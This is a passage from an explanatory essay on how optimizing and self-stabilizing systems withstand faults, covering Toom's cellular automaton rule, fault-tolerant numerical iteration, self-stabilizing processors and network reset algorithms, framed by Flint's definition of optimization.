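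| Target | Words that decode to it | Flips it survives between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Any codeword | 128 | Any number |
| The stored codeword | 8 | 1 |

The choice resembles the one between √2 and the pair ±√2, and again the larger target is of little use to someone who wants the original data back. Lecture notes from MIT describe decoding as irreversible because it discards information. A well-designed decoder discards what the errors introduced and keeps the message, but after two bit flips the Hamming decoder discards part of the message.

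The stored codeword can survive an endless series of faults if they are far enough apart. If each flip is corrected before the next one occurs, the state stays within the eight words in the table's second row. If flips can occur at any time, the smallest fault span is all 128 words.

### Correcting the same bit again and again

Random faults don't wait for corrections. Suppose a memory keeps three copies of a bit. In each round, every copy flips with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and a reliable vote then sets all three to the majority value. The vote fails if two or three copies have flipped, which has probability

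3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

The bit survives 10,000 rounds without a failure with probability (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Copies | Chance of failure per round | Average rounds to first failure | Chance of no failure in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 3,356 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.00000985 | About 101,500 | 91% |

After a failure, all the copies hold the wrong value, and later votes preserve it just as they preserved the right one. A second failure would restore the original value, but only by chance. After 10,000 rounds, a bit stored in three copies is correct with a probability of only 50.1%.

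More copies delay this but cannot prevent it. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, explains why in general. If noise can take a system with finitely many states from any state to any other in one step, the probabilities of its states approach the same long-run values wherever it starts, so the state eventually carries no information about how the system began. The three-copy memory returns to the stored value with probability 99.97% in each round, but over a long enough run it has no tendency to hold that value.

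### Toom's rule

The three-copy memory also needs a reliable device that can read all the copies. Andrei Toom found a rule that needs no such device. It applies to a square grid of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update together, each taking the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Noise then changes some of the results.

Without noise, the rule erases any finite island of 1s in a sea of 0s. In a two-by-two block of 1s, the top right cell has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. On the next step, the top left and bottom right cells change for the same reason, and on the third step the last cell does. A ten-by-ten block disappears in 19 steps. An island of any other shape fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the bottom left. Each step moves the sloping side inwards by one cell, and no 1s appear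 outside the other two sides. The rule treats 0 and 1 alike, so it also erases islands of 0s in a sea of 1s.

A majority vote among a cell and all four of its neighbours works less well than Toom's rule. In a square block of 1s, even a corner cell is in a majority of three to two, so without noise the block never shrinks. According to Gács, simulations suggest that noise favouring neither value would remove a square n cells wide in about n² steps. Noise that favours 1s makes a large island of 1s grow. Under Toom's rule, islands shrink at a constant speed, which weak noise can reduce but not reverse, even if it favours the island. *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes*, a 2026 study of the rule in four dimensions, attributes the suppression of noise to the rule's lopsided choice of neighbours.

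Toom also found a test for whether a rule erases every finite island of 1s. The test covers two-state rules in which changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. In such a rule, certain sets of neighbours force the result to be 0 whenever all their members hold 0. The rule erases every finite island if and only if the smallest convex shapes around each of these sets have no point common to all of them.

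In Toom's rule, any two of the three cells determine the result when they agree. The smallest shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point, so the rule passes the test. In the five-cell vote, any three cells determine the result when they agree. The vote fails the test because every shape contains the central cell.

### Memory under constant noise

Toom proved that rules which pass this test also withstand weak noise. Suppose an infinite grid starts with every cell at 0, and the probability that any n given updates all go wrong is at most εⁿ, where ε is the noise level. The faults can favour one value and need not be independent. The probability that a particular cell is wrong then always stays below a fixed limit, which approaches zero as ε does. Because Toom's rule treats 0 and 1 alike, the same is true of a grid that starts with every cell at 1, so the grid can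 store one bit forever.

The condition is also necessary. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) proves that if a rule of this kind fails to erase some island, then even the weakest noise that only pushes cells towards the wrong value destroys the memory, so the probability that a given cell is still correct falls to zero.

One proof of Toom's theorem traces each wrong cell back to the faults that caused it. If a cell is wrong without a fault of its own, at least two of the three cells it read were wrong one step earlier. Following these errors back in time gives a tree that ends in faults. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) shows that one can choose the tree so that it has at most 4(n − 1) links for n faults. Each extra fault multiplies the number of such trees by at most a constant, and multiplies the probability of the faults by ε. If ε is small enough, the sum of the probabilities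 of all the trees is very small.

Gács applies this argument to a three-dimensional automaton that can compute as well as store information. Each symbol of an ordinary one-dimensional computation is copied into every cell of a plane. At each step, Toom's rule first corrects errors within the planes, and then the cells carry out the computation along lines that cross the planes. If ε is below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, each cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε at any time. Gács and John Reif, who designed this automaton, also showed that finite planes are enough for a finite computation. If the computation uses S cells for T steps, the number of copies of each symbol only has to grow in proportion to the square of log(ST).

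These proven noise limits are far below the limits estimated from simulations. For the original two-dimensional rule with noise towards one value, *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) proves that the memory survives noise up to at least 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and cites a numerical estimate of about 0.053 for the true limit.

A finite grid eventually loses its bit, as the three-copy memory does, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's width. Even an infinite grid does not stay in the state with every cell at 0, because new faults appear somewhere at every step. For Toom's rule to count as an optimizing system under constant noise, the target must be a larger set, such as the states in which only a small fraction of the cells are wrong.

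### Cells in a line

Errors are harder to correct when the cells form a line. Suppose each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. Without noise, a block of two or more 1s never shrinks. With noise, the ends of the block move at random, and new blocks appear before the old ones have gone. Lawrence Gray proved that a line of cells eventually loses all information about its initial state under every noisy two-state rule that uses only these three cells and in which more 1s among the neighbours never make a 0 more likely.

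Researchers conjectured that the same was true of every noisy one-dimensional automaton. Gács refuted this in 1986 with an automaton whose cells simulate a more reliable automaton, which simulates a still more reliable one, and so on without end. Each cell needs a very large number of states. *Squeezing codes* (2025) reports that the design has proved too complicated even to simulate on a computer.

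*Ergodicity without monotonicity* (2026) studies much simpler systems, in which cells with two states update at random times, using only their own state and that of the neighbour on their right. The paper settles some further cases, but it is still an open problem whether all such systems lose their information under noise.

Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, used Gács's result to construct an automaton that loses its information under very weak noise, keeps it under slightly stronger noise and loses it under very strong noise. Flint measures robustness partly by the size of the perturbations a system can absorb, but no single maximum size separates the noise levels this automaton can withstand from those it can't.

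### Newer rules, with and without a clock

For a long time, Toom's rule was almost the only simple example of a memory that withstands this kind of noise. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) used neural networks to search for others in two dimensions. Some of the rules it found keep information only when noise is present. The paper also proves that, when all cells update together, majority voting gives a robust memory if and only if no half-turn about a cell maps the group of voters onto itself. Toom's three voters meet this condition, but a cell and its four neighbours don't.

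Squeezing codes use two alternating steps instead of a vote. In one version, a cell first becomes 1 if it or either horizontal neighbour holds 1. On the next step, it stays 1 only if it and both vertical neighbours hold 1. A block of 1s 10 cells wide and 4 high first spreads to a width of 12, then shrinks to a height of 2. It then spreads to a width of 14 and disappears. Islands of 0s also disappear, but by getting narrower instead of flatter.

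The guarantee for this version assumes that every cell performs the same kind of step at the same time, so a change of schedule could undo it, as with the two colour-switching machines. In simulations where cells updated at independent random times, some squeezing codes remained robust and others failed. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, proved that the version described above still works with random timing under weak noise, even when the two kinds of step occur at somewhat different rates.

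Chakraborty and Lee's proof groups cells into large blocks and many updates into one longer step, so that random timing averages out. Apart from rare failures, the blocks remove errors at least as well as a synchronized rule that erases islands. The proof treats these failures as noise, which Toom's theorem covers. The same code is unstable in three dimensions, so they also designed a rule that works in both two and three dimensions.

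*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses corrections like Toom's at many scales to protect quantum information and compute with it. The same local rule applies at all times, with no outside controller scheduling the corrections.

### Random faults in a numerical iteration

Numerical iterations have a milder version of the problem because their target is the solution of an equation that the program still has, rather than a stored value that a fault can erase. The Jacobi method recovers from a single fault, as *Quantifying the Impact of Single Bit Flips on Floating Point Arithmetic* proves for a bit flip in its arithmetic, but repeated faults can keep an iteration's average estimate far from the solution. Suppose the rule x/2 + 1 has a 10% chance at each step of a fault that adds 1,000 to the result. Each fault's effect halves at every later step, but new faults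 keep arriving. If m is the average estimate over many runs, the next average is m/2 + 1 + 100, so the average settles at 202 instead of 2.

Stoyanov and Webster (2015), in *Numerical analysis of fixed point algorithms in the presence of hardware faults*, consider update rules that multiply the distance between any two estimates by at most r < 1 at each step. Each time the program calculates a new estimate, a fault occurs with probability p and adds a random error of any size and unknown distribution. They assume that faults don't damage the stored data and that the program's checks, which take much less computation than the updates, run reliably.

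Stoyanov and Webster call a method convergent if enough work makes both the mean and the variance of the error as small as desired, whatever the distribution of the faults. The ordinary iteration fails this test for every p above zero, because a fault in the last step can be arbitrarily large and no later step can shrink the error it causes.

Their remedy relies on each step of an undisturbed run being at most r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1. The program accepts a new estimate only if the step to it is shorter than α times the previous step, where α is greater than r and at most 1. Otherwise it calculates the estimate again. The first step has no previous step to compare with, so the program uses a bound on the distance from the starting point to the solution. Large errors fail the check, and later iterations shrink the small ones that pass.

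If j faults occur in k accepted iterations, the theorem bounds the remaining error by

C rᵏ⁻ʲ(1 + α)ʲ

where C depends on the start and the settings but not on the size of the faults. Each fault costs at most one iteration's progress and a further factor of 1 + α. Averaging over the number of faults gives two conditions for convergence:

p < (1 − r)/(1 + α − r) for the mean

p < (1 − r²)/((1 + α)² − r²) for the variance

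Each iteration of x/2 + 1 normally halves the error, which is the distance from the fixed point x = 2. Suppose a disturbance makes the error double instead, with probability p at each step. The mean error still converges to zero if p is below 1/3, and the variance does too if p is below 1/5.

The check can also reject a correct estimate. Suppose a run of x/2 + 1 has just gone from 6 to 4. The next estimate should be 3, but a fault adds 1.5 and makes it 4.5. The program accepts this estimate because the step from 4 has length only 0.5. The next correct estimate is 3.25, but reaching it takes a step of 1.25, which is now too long. Without a further rule, the program would reject 3.25 forever. Stoyanov and Webster therefore accept a rejected estimate if a second calculation gives nearly the same result, since two separate faults are unlikely to produce the same error. This assumption fails if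 a fault adds the same amount d at every step. The modified program then settles at 2 + 2d, as the original rule did.

They tested both methods on 10,000 linear equations from a heat-flow problem, using the Jacobi method with r ≈ 0.803. Without faults, it needed 83 iterations. With faults in 10% of iterations and errors between 10⁻⁹ and 10¹⁰ in size, the ordinary method's mean error over 10,000 runs did not converge within 1,500 iterations. One run reached the required accuracy after about 500 iterations because it had a long stretch without faults. With the check, three sample runs with faults in 20% of iterations all finished in under 100 iterations, and the mean error still converged with faults in 30% of iterations.

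These fault rates exceed the theoretical limits, which assume that every fault does as much damage as the check allows. For α = 1, the limits are 0.106 for the variance and 0.165 for the mean. Stoyanov and Webster also simulated faults that do this maximum damage.

| Probability of a worst-case fault | Result with the check |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | Mean and variance converge |
| 0.11 and 0.13 | Mean converges, with large fluctuations |
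| 0.14 | Mean converges too slowly to be practical |
| 0.17 | No convergence |

### A long stay instead of a permanent one

Some algorithms leave their target even without faults, and their designers accept this if it happens rarely enough. In *Time-optimal Loosely-stabilizing Leader Election in Population Protocols*, Sudo, Eguchi and colleagues (2020) study identical machines that meet in random pairs and must keep exactly one leader. No self-stabilizing algorithm can do this unless every machine knows the exact number of machines.

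To see why, suppose one algorithm worked for both 10 and 20 machines. In a population of 20 with a single leader, 10 of the other machines might by chance meet only one another for a long time. They could not distinguish this from being the whole population, so they would eventually elect a leader, and the 20 machines would then have two.

Such a long run of meetings is possible but very unlikely, so a weaker guarantee is still available. Loose stabilization has two requirements for some set of safe states:

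- From every state, the average time to reach a safe state is at most a stated limit, the convergence time.
- From every safe state, the machines keep the same single leader for at least a stated average time, the holding time.

Sudo and colleagues measure time as the number of meetings divided by n, the number of machines. Their algorithm has a convergence time of order τ log n and a holding time of order at least n^τ, for any τ of at least 1 that the designer chooses. Doubling τ roughly doubles the convergence time but squares the order of the minimum holding time. The machines need only a rough upper limit on n. No algorithm with a holding time this long can converge more than a constant factor faster.

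*Almost Time-Optimal Loosely-Stabilizing Leader Election on Arbitrary Graphs Without Identifiers* (Kanaya, Eguchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a randomized algorithm for electing a leader in networks where only linked machines can meet. In a network with m links and n machines, where n is at most N, the algorithm converges in an average of order mN log n meetings and then keeps its leader for at least order e^(2N) meetings. For N = 50, e^(2N) is about 3 × 10⁴³.

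A loosely stabilizing algorithm, whose guarantee is temporary, can even help a fully self-stabilizing algorithm achieve a permanent one. *Complementary Time-Space Tradeoff for Self-Stabilizing Leader Election* (2025) describes a fully self-stabilizing algorithm with several parts that need a single leader while they run. A loosely stabilizing algorithm runs alongside them to provide that leader and, with high probability, keeps it long enough for them to finish.

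## The parts that must stay intact

The noise that Toom's rule withstands changes the cells' states but not the rule they apply. All the guarantees so far similarly cover only changes to some variables and assume that the rest of the system stays intact.

### One program, part by part

Suppose Flint's square-root program has started from 1 and is still below √2 when someone changes one part of it.

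| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Becomes 10 | Reaches √2 |
| Value of (x² − 2)² | Any | Reaches √2, because nothing uses this value |
| Slope | Becomes 0 just before the stopping test | Stops at once, wherever the estimate is |
| Step size | 0.001 becomes 0.002 | Reaches √2 in about half as many steps |
| Step size | 0.001 becomes −0.001 | Goes to 0 |
| Constant 2 | Becomes 3 | Goes to √3 |
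| Stopping threshold | 10⁻⁸ becomes 10 | Stops at once |
| Position in the program | Jumps past the loop | Returns the current estimate |
| Position in the program | Jumps back to the first line | Starts again from 1 and reaches √2 |

The program corrects its estimate on every pass. It reads the constant, the step size and the threshold but never writes to them, so a change to any of these is permanent. Such a change can still be harmless. For example, in exact arithmetic, a run that starts at 1 converges to √2 with any step size between 0 and 1/8.

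The slope is a less obvious weak point. The program recalculates it on every pass, so a wrong slope usually causes only one wrong step. But if the slope is wrong during the test, that one fault can end the run.

Even when only the estimate is corrupted, the run doesn't always recover. The standard format stores the estimate in 64 bits, and the effect of flipping one at the start of a pass depends on which bit it is. Flipping any of the 52 fraction bits leaves the estimate between 1 and 2, so the run recovers. Flipping the sign bit makes the run converge to −√2. Flipping any of five of the 11 exponent bits makes the estimate smaller but still large enough for the run to recover, while flipping any of another five makes it so small that the program stops at once near 0. Flipping the remaining exponent bit turns the estimate into "not a number", which never passes the stopping test, so the loop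 runs forever.

The run therefore recovers √2 from 57 of the 64 possible flips, or 89%, compared with about 0.8% of random replacements.

### Code, identifiers and inputs in a network

A self-stabilizing network can recover from any values in its variables, but its designers assume that the rest of the system stays intact. The lecture notes *Self-Stabilization and Recovery* require the program code and the hardware's capabilities to stay unchanged, and communication to work properly once the faults have stopped. The notes also raise the question of what would happen if a single flipped bit made a machine stop running the algorithm.

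In Dijkstra's ring, the code specifies that only machine 0 follows the exceptional rule. Suppose a fault makes machine 2 in a ring of four follow that rule too. The ring can then reach the state (0, 0, 1, 1). Machines 0 and 2 can move only if they match their left neighbours, and machines 1 and 3 only if they differ from theirs. No machine meets its condition in this state, so the ring is stuck.

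Identifiers must also stay intact. In the colouring rule described earlier, a machine changes colour only if a neighbour with the same colour has a larger identifier. If a fault gives two linked machines the same identifier and the same colour, and they have no other neighbours, neither will ever change colour.

A wrong input, by contrast, doesn't stop an algorithm from working. In *Self-Stabilizing Silent Disjunction in an Anonymous Network*, Datta, Devismes and Larmore give an algorithm in which every machine must determine whether any machine in the network has an input bit of 1. The application sets these bits, and the algorithm can't change them. If all the bits are 0 and a fault changes one to 1, every machine's output should become 1. This result is acceptable by the standard in the lecture notes, since the outputs are correct for the new inputs.

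The same notes describe a general way for a network to use protected inputs to repair everything else. It works for any deterministic algorithm in which all the machines run in step for a fixed number of rounds, R. Each machine keeps R copies of itself, one for each round, and repeatedly sends its neighbours the messages of all the copies. The first copy's state depends only on the machine's input, so its messages are correct as soon as the faults stop. Those messages correct the second copies, which correct the third, and so on. After R time units, where one unit is the longest message delay, every output is correct.

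The construction needs more protected data in some cases. If R depends on the size of the network, the code must contain an upper limit on that size. A randomized algorithm would keep changing its output, so the notes suggest storing a fixed list of random bits in program memory.

### Stopping and falling silent

A program that has stopped can't repair its output. The lecture notes use this fact to prove that a self-stabilizing algorithm can never terminate, with one exception.

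Suppose a machine must give different outputs in two situations. In the first situation, it runs its algorithm until it stops. If a transient fault puts the machine into that same stopped state in the second situation, it will keep the first output forever, even though that output is now wrong.

The exception is a machine for which one output is always correct. For example, machines with different identifiers can use them as colours, which always gives a proper colouring.

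If someone changes the estimate to 10 after Flint's loop has ended, it stays at 10. The exception doesn't apply here, even though the correct answer is always √2, because the program keeps its answer in a variable that a fault can change. If the 2 is an input, the proof applies directly, since a program that has stopped at √2 will not respond when the input becomes 3.

After a silent algorithm stops changing, a real machine running it must keep checking whether it can move again. In the model that Datta and colleagues use, each possible move has a condition, called a guard, on the variables of a machine and its neighbours. A run ends when no guard is true, but a later fault can make a guard true and allow the machine to move again.

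A small change would make Flint's program work this way. When the slope is small, it would skip the update and check again instead of leaving the loop. If someone then changed the final estimate to 10, the program would bring it back close to √2.

This version is still not self-stabilizing. Datta and colleagues point out that a silent algorithm must give the correct output in every state where no machine can move, but the modified program also falls silent at 0 and near −√2. It also never signals that it has finished, so someone reading the estimate has to judge whether the program has had enough time since the last fault.

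### Protecting the processor and its software

Shlomi Dolev and colleagues tried to extend self-stabilization to the layers that run the algorithm. *Self-stabilization as a foundation for autonomic computing* (2007), a position paper, brings together a processor, an operating system, a compiler and a recovery tool for applications.

The processor matters because even undamaged code is useless if the processor doesn't run it. A register called the program counter holds the address of the next instruction. Boelmann, Weis and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Stabilizing Micro Controller for Large-Scale Sensor Networks*, explain how a bit error in this register can keep a program from running correctly even if the program is stored in read-only memory. Many instructions include numbers as well as a command. If the program counter points to one of these numbers, the processor may treat the number as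 a command and can end up in an endless loop that isn't part of the program.

The usual protection is a watchdog timer, which restarts the processor unless the program resets the timer regularly. According to Boelmann and colleagues, the first self-stabilizing processor by Dolev and co-workers used a watchdog that restarts the processor if it stops fetching, decoding and executing instructions. This watchdog would not catch a loop of accidental commands, because the processor is still executing instructions.

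*Apparatus and Methods for Stabilization of Processors*, a patent application by Dolev and Haviv (2008), describes a later design in which an external circuit protects an ordinary processor by restarting it at intervals. Before each restart, the software saves the data it needs. Afterwards, restoration code checks whether the saved state is consistent and repairs it if necessary. The software also checks addresses before jumping to them. *Stabilization enabling technology* reports a demonstration of this approach on Intel's XScale processor core. The scheme still depends on the restart circuit and an intact copy of the restoration code.

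Boelmann and colleagues object that saving the program counter can also save an error in it. If the counter points to a number inside an instruction, the restart may restore that address, and the processor may never reach the address checks.

Boelmann and colleagues propose several designs for the MSP 430, a small processor common in sensors. All require code in read-only memory, a processor that can't run anything from ordinary memory, and a watchdog timer that nothing can turn off. One design lets only a single instruction reset the watchdog. The hardware compares the program counter with an address in read-only memory and restarts the processor if they differ. Another adds a special reset command, designed so that a processor that reaches it by accident either returns to real instructions or reaches an invalid one and restarts. Boelmann and colleagues analysed these designs and estimated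 their overhead, including the extra code.

A fault may corrupt the watchdog's count. This does no lasting harm, because the count keeps rising until it triggers a restart. But the counting circuit has to work again once the fault is over.

For operating systems, Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, present three approaches:

- Reinstall the whole system periodically and restart it.
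- Reinstall only the executable code, and check that the system's variables satisfy certain conditions.
- Write a very small operating system that is self-stabilizing by design.

Reinstalling can repair damaged code, which a self-stabilizing algorithm normally can't do, but it needs an undamaged copy and something to start the reinstallation. Prototypes were built for Intel's Pentium processor.

Translating a program into machine instructions can also destroy self-stabilization. Dolev, Haviv and Sagiv (2005), in *Self-stabilization Preserving Compiler*, designed a compiler to prevent this. One problem is that the translated program may have variables that the original did not. For example, an ordinary compiler might save time by copying a constant into a register before a loop and never refreshing it. A fault can then damage this copy, which does not exist in the original program.

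A program translated by the new compiler eventually behaves like the original from any starting state. This guarantee assumes that the translated code runs on a self-stabilizing processor and operating system. The project's page, *Self-Stabilization Preserving Compiler*, offers a working version of the compiler, with Dijkstra's ring as a sample program.

### The whole computer as the state

These projects follow part of Flint's advice to treat a computer's physical arrangement as its state. In *The ground of optimization*, the basin for gradient descent is therefore the set of all arrangements that contain a "viable" computer running the algorithm.

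This description includes the constant, the step size and the program counter, which are missing if the state is only the estimate, but it gives the wrong basin. Flint assumes a convex function and says the algorithm will then certainly reach the minimum. The function x⁴ is convex, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 replaces x with x(1 − 0.004x²) at each step, which diverges when x starts at 23. Flint's basin therefore includes a viable computer running the algorithm from 23, even though it never reaches the target.

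The description can also leave out states that belong in the basin. For example, a computer stuck in a loop of accidental commands isn't running the algorithm, but it may still reach the target if a watchdog will soon restart it.

Finding the physical basin exactly is impractical. The estimate alone has only 64 bits, so one can check every single-bit change by hand. But a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 100 billion bits, and the effect of changing one depends on the operating system, the compiler and what the machine is doing at the time. Many changes would have no effect, while others would stop the program or alter its answer.

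Work on self-stabilizing hardware uses a description between these two. The state is the contents of the registers and ordinary memory, all of which may be wrong, while the circuits and read-only memory are assumed to stay intact. This state includes far more than the estimate, but the description is still precise enough for proofs. It explicitly excludes physical damage, whereas the word "viable" leaves that exclusion implicit.

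### Changing the target with one bit

Changing the 2 in Flint's program to 3 is an exact example of retargetability, which for Flint also means that the new system is equally robust. The change flips only one bit, whether the computer stores the number as an integer or in the standard 64-bit floating-point format.

The program approximates √c, where c is the constant, and its estimates diverge if they start beyond √(c + 500). Changing c from 2 to 3 raises this limit only from √502 (about 22.41) to √503 (about 22.43). Near the target, each step now removes 2.4% of the error instead of 1.6%. The new system is therefore about as robust as the old one and slightly faster.

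Flipping other bits in the integer 2 gives 6, 10, 18, 34, 66 or 130, and the program can find the square root of each. But flipping the bit worth 256 gives 258, which makes the steps too large. Starting from 1, the estimate ends up alternating between about 14.5 and 17.3 instead of settling at √258 (about 16.1).

Changing a number in the source code may also have a different effect from changing it in memory. The expression x² − 2 contains two 2s, and a compiler may store them as a single constant. If a fault changes that constant to 3, the program solves x³ − 3 = 0 and converges to the cube root of 3, about 1.442.

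Flint imagined a robot that moves a ball to the lowest point in a valley, but would move it to the highest point if a sign in its code were flipped. Changing the sign of the step size has the same effect here. With a step size of −0.001, the program climbs (x² − 2)². From any start between −√2 and √2, it approaches 0, where the function has a local peak. From further out, the estimate grows without limit, so the change makes the system less robust.

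Retargetability conflicts with robustness if both concern the same bit. A flip that changes the target from √2 to √3 is useful to someone who wants √3 but a fault to someone who wants √2. Dolev and Haviv's patent application describes a switch that addresses this conflict. In the "setup" position, an operator can change the software's configuration. Moving the switch to "runtime" copies the configuration into read-only memory, and the hardware then ignores any attempt to overwrite it.

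### A robust object and a brittle engine

Flint suggests that systems with a clear division between engine and object may be robust to changes in the object but brittle to changes in the engine. The square-root program largely fits this description. The estimate is the object, and it recovers from most single-bit changes. The constant and the instructions belong to the engine, and nothing in the program repairs them. The step size also belongs to the engine, but it can change considerably without affecting the answer.

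The division is harder to draw in a self-stabilizing network. The machines in Dijkstra's ring correct their numbers, but those numbers also determine which machine may move next. The research community's page *Self-Stabilization* makes a similar point by comparing the field with control theory, where a controller keeps another system stable. In self-stabilization, faults can also change the controller's own state, so the controller must be able to recover too.

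A commenter on Flint's essay argued that brittleness is a useful sign of an engine but not a reliable definition. The commenter gave the example of a well-built AI that keeps working when a server fails or a disk is corrupted, and ideally even when its own code has minor bugs. Such an AI would still be the engine without being brittle.

Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI. He said most AI systems of the time relied on computing equipment that their surroundings mostly left undisturbed, and that this reliance tended to make them brittle. He thought a robust AI would need a core that returns to a stable state after a disturbance, because hardening only makes disturbances less likely.

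The self-stabilizing computers illustrate both hardening and recovery. Read-only memory hardens the code by preventing changes to it, while periodic reinstallation lets the code change and then restores it. Reinstallation turns the operating system from part of the engine into something a smaller engine repairs. That smaller engine can be little more than a timer and a protected copy of the code, but if either is permanently damaged, the repairs stop.

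## Resets, assignments and one-step solutions

Periodic reinstallation restores an operating system by overwriting it, whether or not a fault has damaged it. A program can similarly overwrite a single variable with the same value again and again. By Flint's criteria, such a program does better than Newton's method, although few people would say that it optimizes anything. Other programs clearly optimize but find the answer in one step, and Flint's definition seems to exclude them for that reason.

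### A program that only clears a variable

The program mentioned earlier that keeps setting a variable to 0 comes from a commenter on Flint's essay. We can write its rule as "replace x with c", where c is a stored constant equal to 0. The program recovers from any change to x, and it divides clearly into x and the part that acts on x. Changing c to 3 makes every run end at 3 instead, and the program remains just as robust. It therefore does well on all three of Flint's dimensions.

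If c is 1.414213562373095, the same rule produces √2 and is more robust than Newton's rule, since it also recovers from 0 and −1. But someone has to know the answer already, whereas retargeting Newton's rule to √3 only requires supplying the 3.

Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin, but not by any particular amount. Another reader wondered whether a target with one state fewer than the whole space would be enough, and suggested comparing the sizes of the two sets. One way to do this is to calculate

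log₂(states in the basin / states in the target)

which is the number of times one would have to halve the basin to reach the size of the target. The unit is the bit.

| System | States in the basin | States in the target | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit variable, repeatedly cleared | 2⁶⁴ | 1 | 64 |
| Newton's rule for √2 in 64-bit arithmetic | About 2⁶³ | 1 | 63 |
| Dijkstra's ring, ten machines and ten values | 10¹⁰ | 820 | 23.5 |
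| Dijkstra's ring, four machines and four values | 256 | 40 | 2.7 |
| The same four-machine ring, with one state left out of the target | 256 | 255 | 0.006 |

The last row is a valid target set if all four machines have privileges in the missing state. The ring leaves such a state on its first move and can't return to it.

The score measures how much the set of possible states shrinks, not how hard the system was to design. Dijkstra spent months looking for his self-stabilizing ring, but the four-machine version scores less than clearing three bits of memory. The score also depends on how the computer stores a number, so clearing a 128-bit variable scores twice as much as clearing a 64-bit one.

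The commenter pointed out that one can inflate any system's score this way by adding dummy variables that the program always sets to zero. One 64-bit dummy variable multiplies the basin of the four-machine ring by 2⁶⁴ and leaves the target the same size, so the score rises from 2.7 to 66.7 bits even though the ring behaves as before. Memory that the program ignores doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the basin and the target by the same factor.

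Researchers who applied Flint's idea to Conway's Game of Life met a similar problem. In this game, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and a cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. Isolated live cells scattered far enough from a pattern therefore die without affecting it, so every finite pattern would count as an optimizing system. A reader suggested treating parts that don't affect each other as separate systems. For the padded ring, this would give the ring 2.7 bits and the dummy variable 64. This removes the padding from the ring's score, but the program that only clears a variable keeps its full score.

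A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted, objected that the basin is a matter of choice. She imagined a bottle cap that lets water in but not out. If the basin contains only the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, it equals the target. If it also contains arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, the bottle becomes an optimizing system. Flint's definition can handle this case, because the larger basin exists whether or not anyone considers it, whereas with an ordinary cap there is no larger basin. The dummy variables remain a problem because the definition can't determine which variables to count.

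### Recovery by starting again

Networks can also recover by erasing their state, which makes it possible to convert many ordinary algorithms into self-stabilizing ones. Shmuel Katz and Kenneth Perry published the first general method. *Self-Stabilization by Tree Correction* (Varghese, Arora and Gouda, 1997) describes it as having a leader that periodically checks the whole network and resets it to a good state if anything is wrong. The method is mainly a proof that conversion is possible. It requires infinite memory in every machine and keeps taking snapshots even after the network has recovered, according to *Making local algorithms efficiently self-stabilizing in arbitrary asynchronous environments* (Devismes, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2023).

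Cheaper methods let each machine check only its own neighbourhood. Devismes and Johnen (2019), in *Self-Stabilizing Distributed Cooperative Reset*, present one that works under an unfair distributed daemon and doesn't need identifiers. Every machine gets two extra variables, a reset status and a distance. A typical recovery goes as follows:

1. Each machine checks whether its state is consistent with its neighbours' states. The ordinary algorithm runs as long as the checks pass.
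2. A machine whose check fails stops the algorithm, returns its variables to a fixed starting state and begins a reset at distance 0. If a neighbour is already spreading a reset, the machine joins that one instead.
3. The neighbours join too, even if their own states look correct. Each takes a distance one greater than the smallest distance among the neighbours spreading the reset.
4. When the reset can spread no further, confirmations travel back to the machine that began it.
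5. That machine ends its part in the reset, and the others follow outwards. A machine resumes the algorithm once it and all its neighbours have finished.

Several machines may begin resets at once, and the distances keep these resets from blocking one another. A fault can also corrupt the status or the distance, and the machines respond to an inconsistency in either with a reset.

In a network of n machines, all the states are consistent again within 3n rounds, and each machine makes at most 3n + 3 moves during the recovery. The algorithm still has to redo its work afterward.

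A reset can repair the earlier label-propagation example, in which a false label of 1 spread through the linked points 3 and 4 for good. Suppose that each point has its own machine, which stores the distance its label has travelled as well as the label. A machine starts with its own number at distance 0, and adds 1 to the distance when it copies a neighbour's smaller label. Its check passes in two cases:

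- It holds its own number at distance 0.
- It holds a number below its own, and some neighbour has either a smaller label or the same label at a smaller distance.

If machines 3 and 4 both hold the label 1, at least one of them fails this check, because they can't each have a smaller distance than the other. The reset returns them to labels 3 and 4, and machine 4 then copies the 3, which makes the labels correct again without computing what the damaged ones should have been.

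Devismes and Johnen set several conditions on the algorithm:

- A machine's check may use only its own variables and its neighbours', and the algorithm's own steps must never make a passing check fail.
- The algorithm must leave the reset's variables alone, and a machine must pause it if its check fails or if it or a neighbour is taking part in a reset.
- If a machine and all its neighbours are in their starting states, the machine's check must pass.

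The code must also remain intact. A reset begins only when a check fails, so the algorithm must be able to finish correctly from any state that passes every check. Dijkstra's ring can't meet this requirement in its original form, because no local check can detect two distant privileges.

A reset can discard a lot of good work because of one bad variable. Bitton, Emek and Izumi (2021) reduce this waste in *A Fully Adaptive Self-Stabilizing Transformer for LCL Problems*, for a class of problems whose solutions machines can check locally. The self-stabilizing algorithms their method produces run in synchronized steps, and their recovery time depends on how many machines suffered faults rather than on the size of the network. The guarantee therefore applies even to infinite networks, as long as no machine has more than a fixed number of neighbours.

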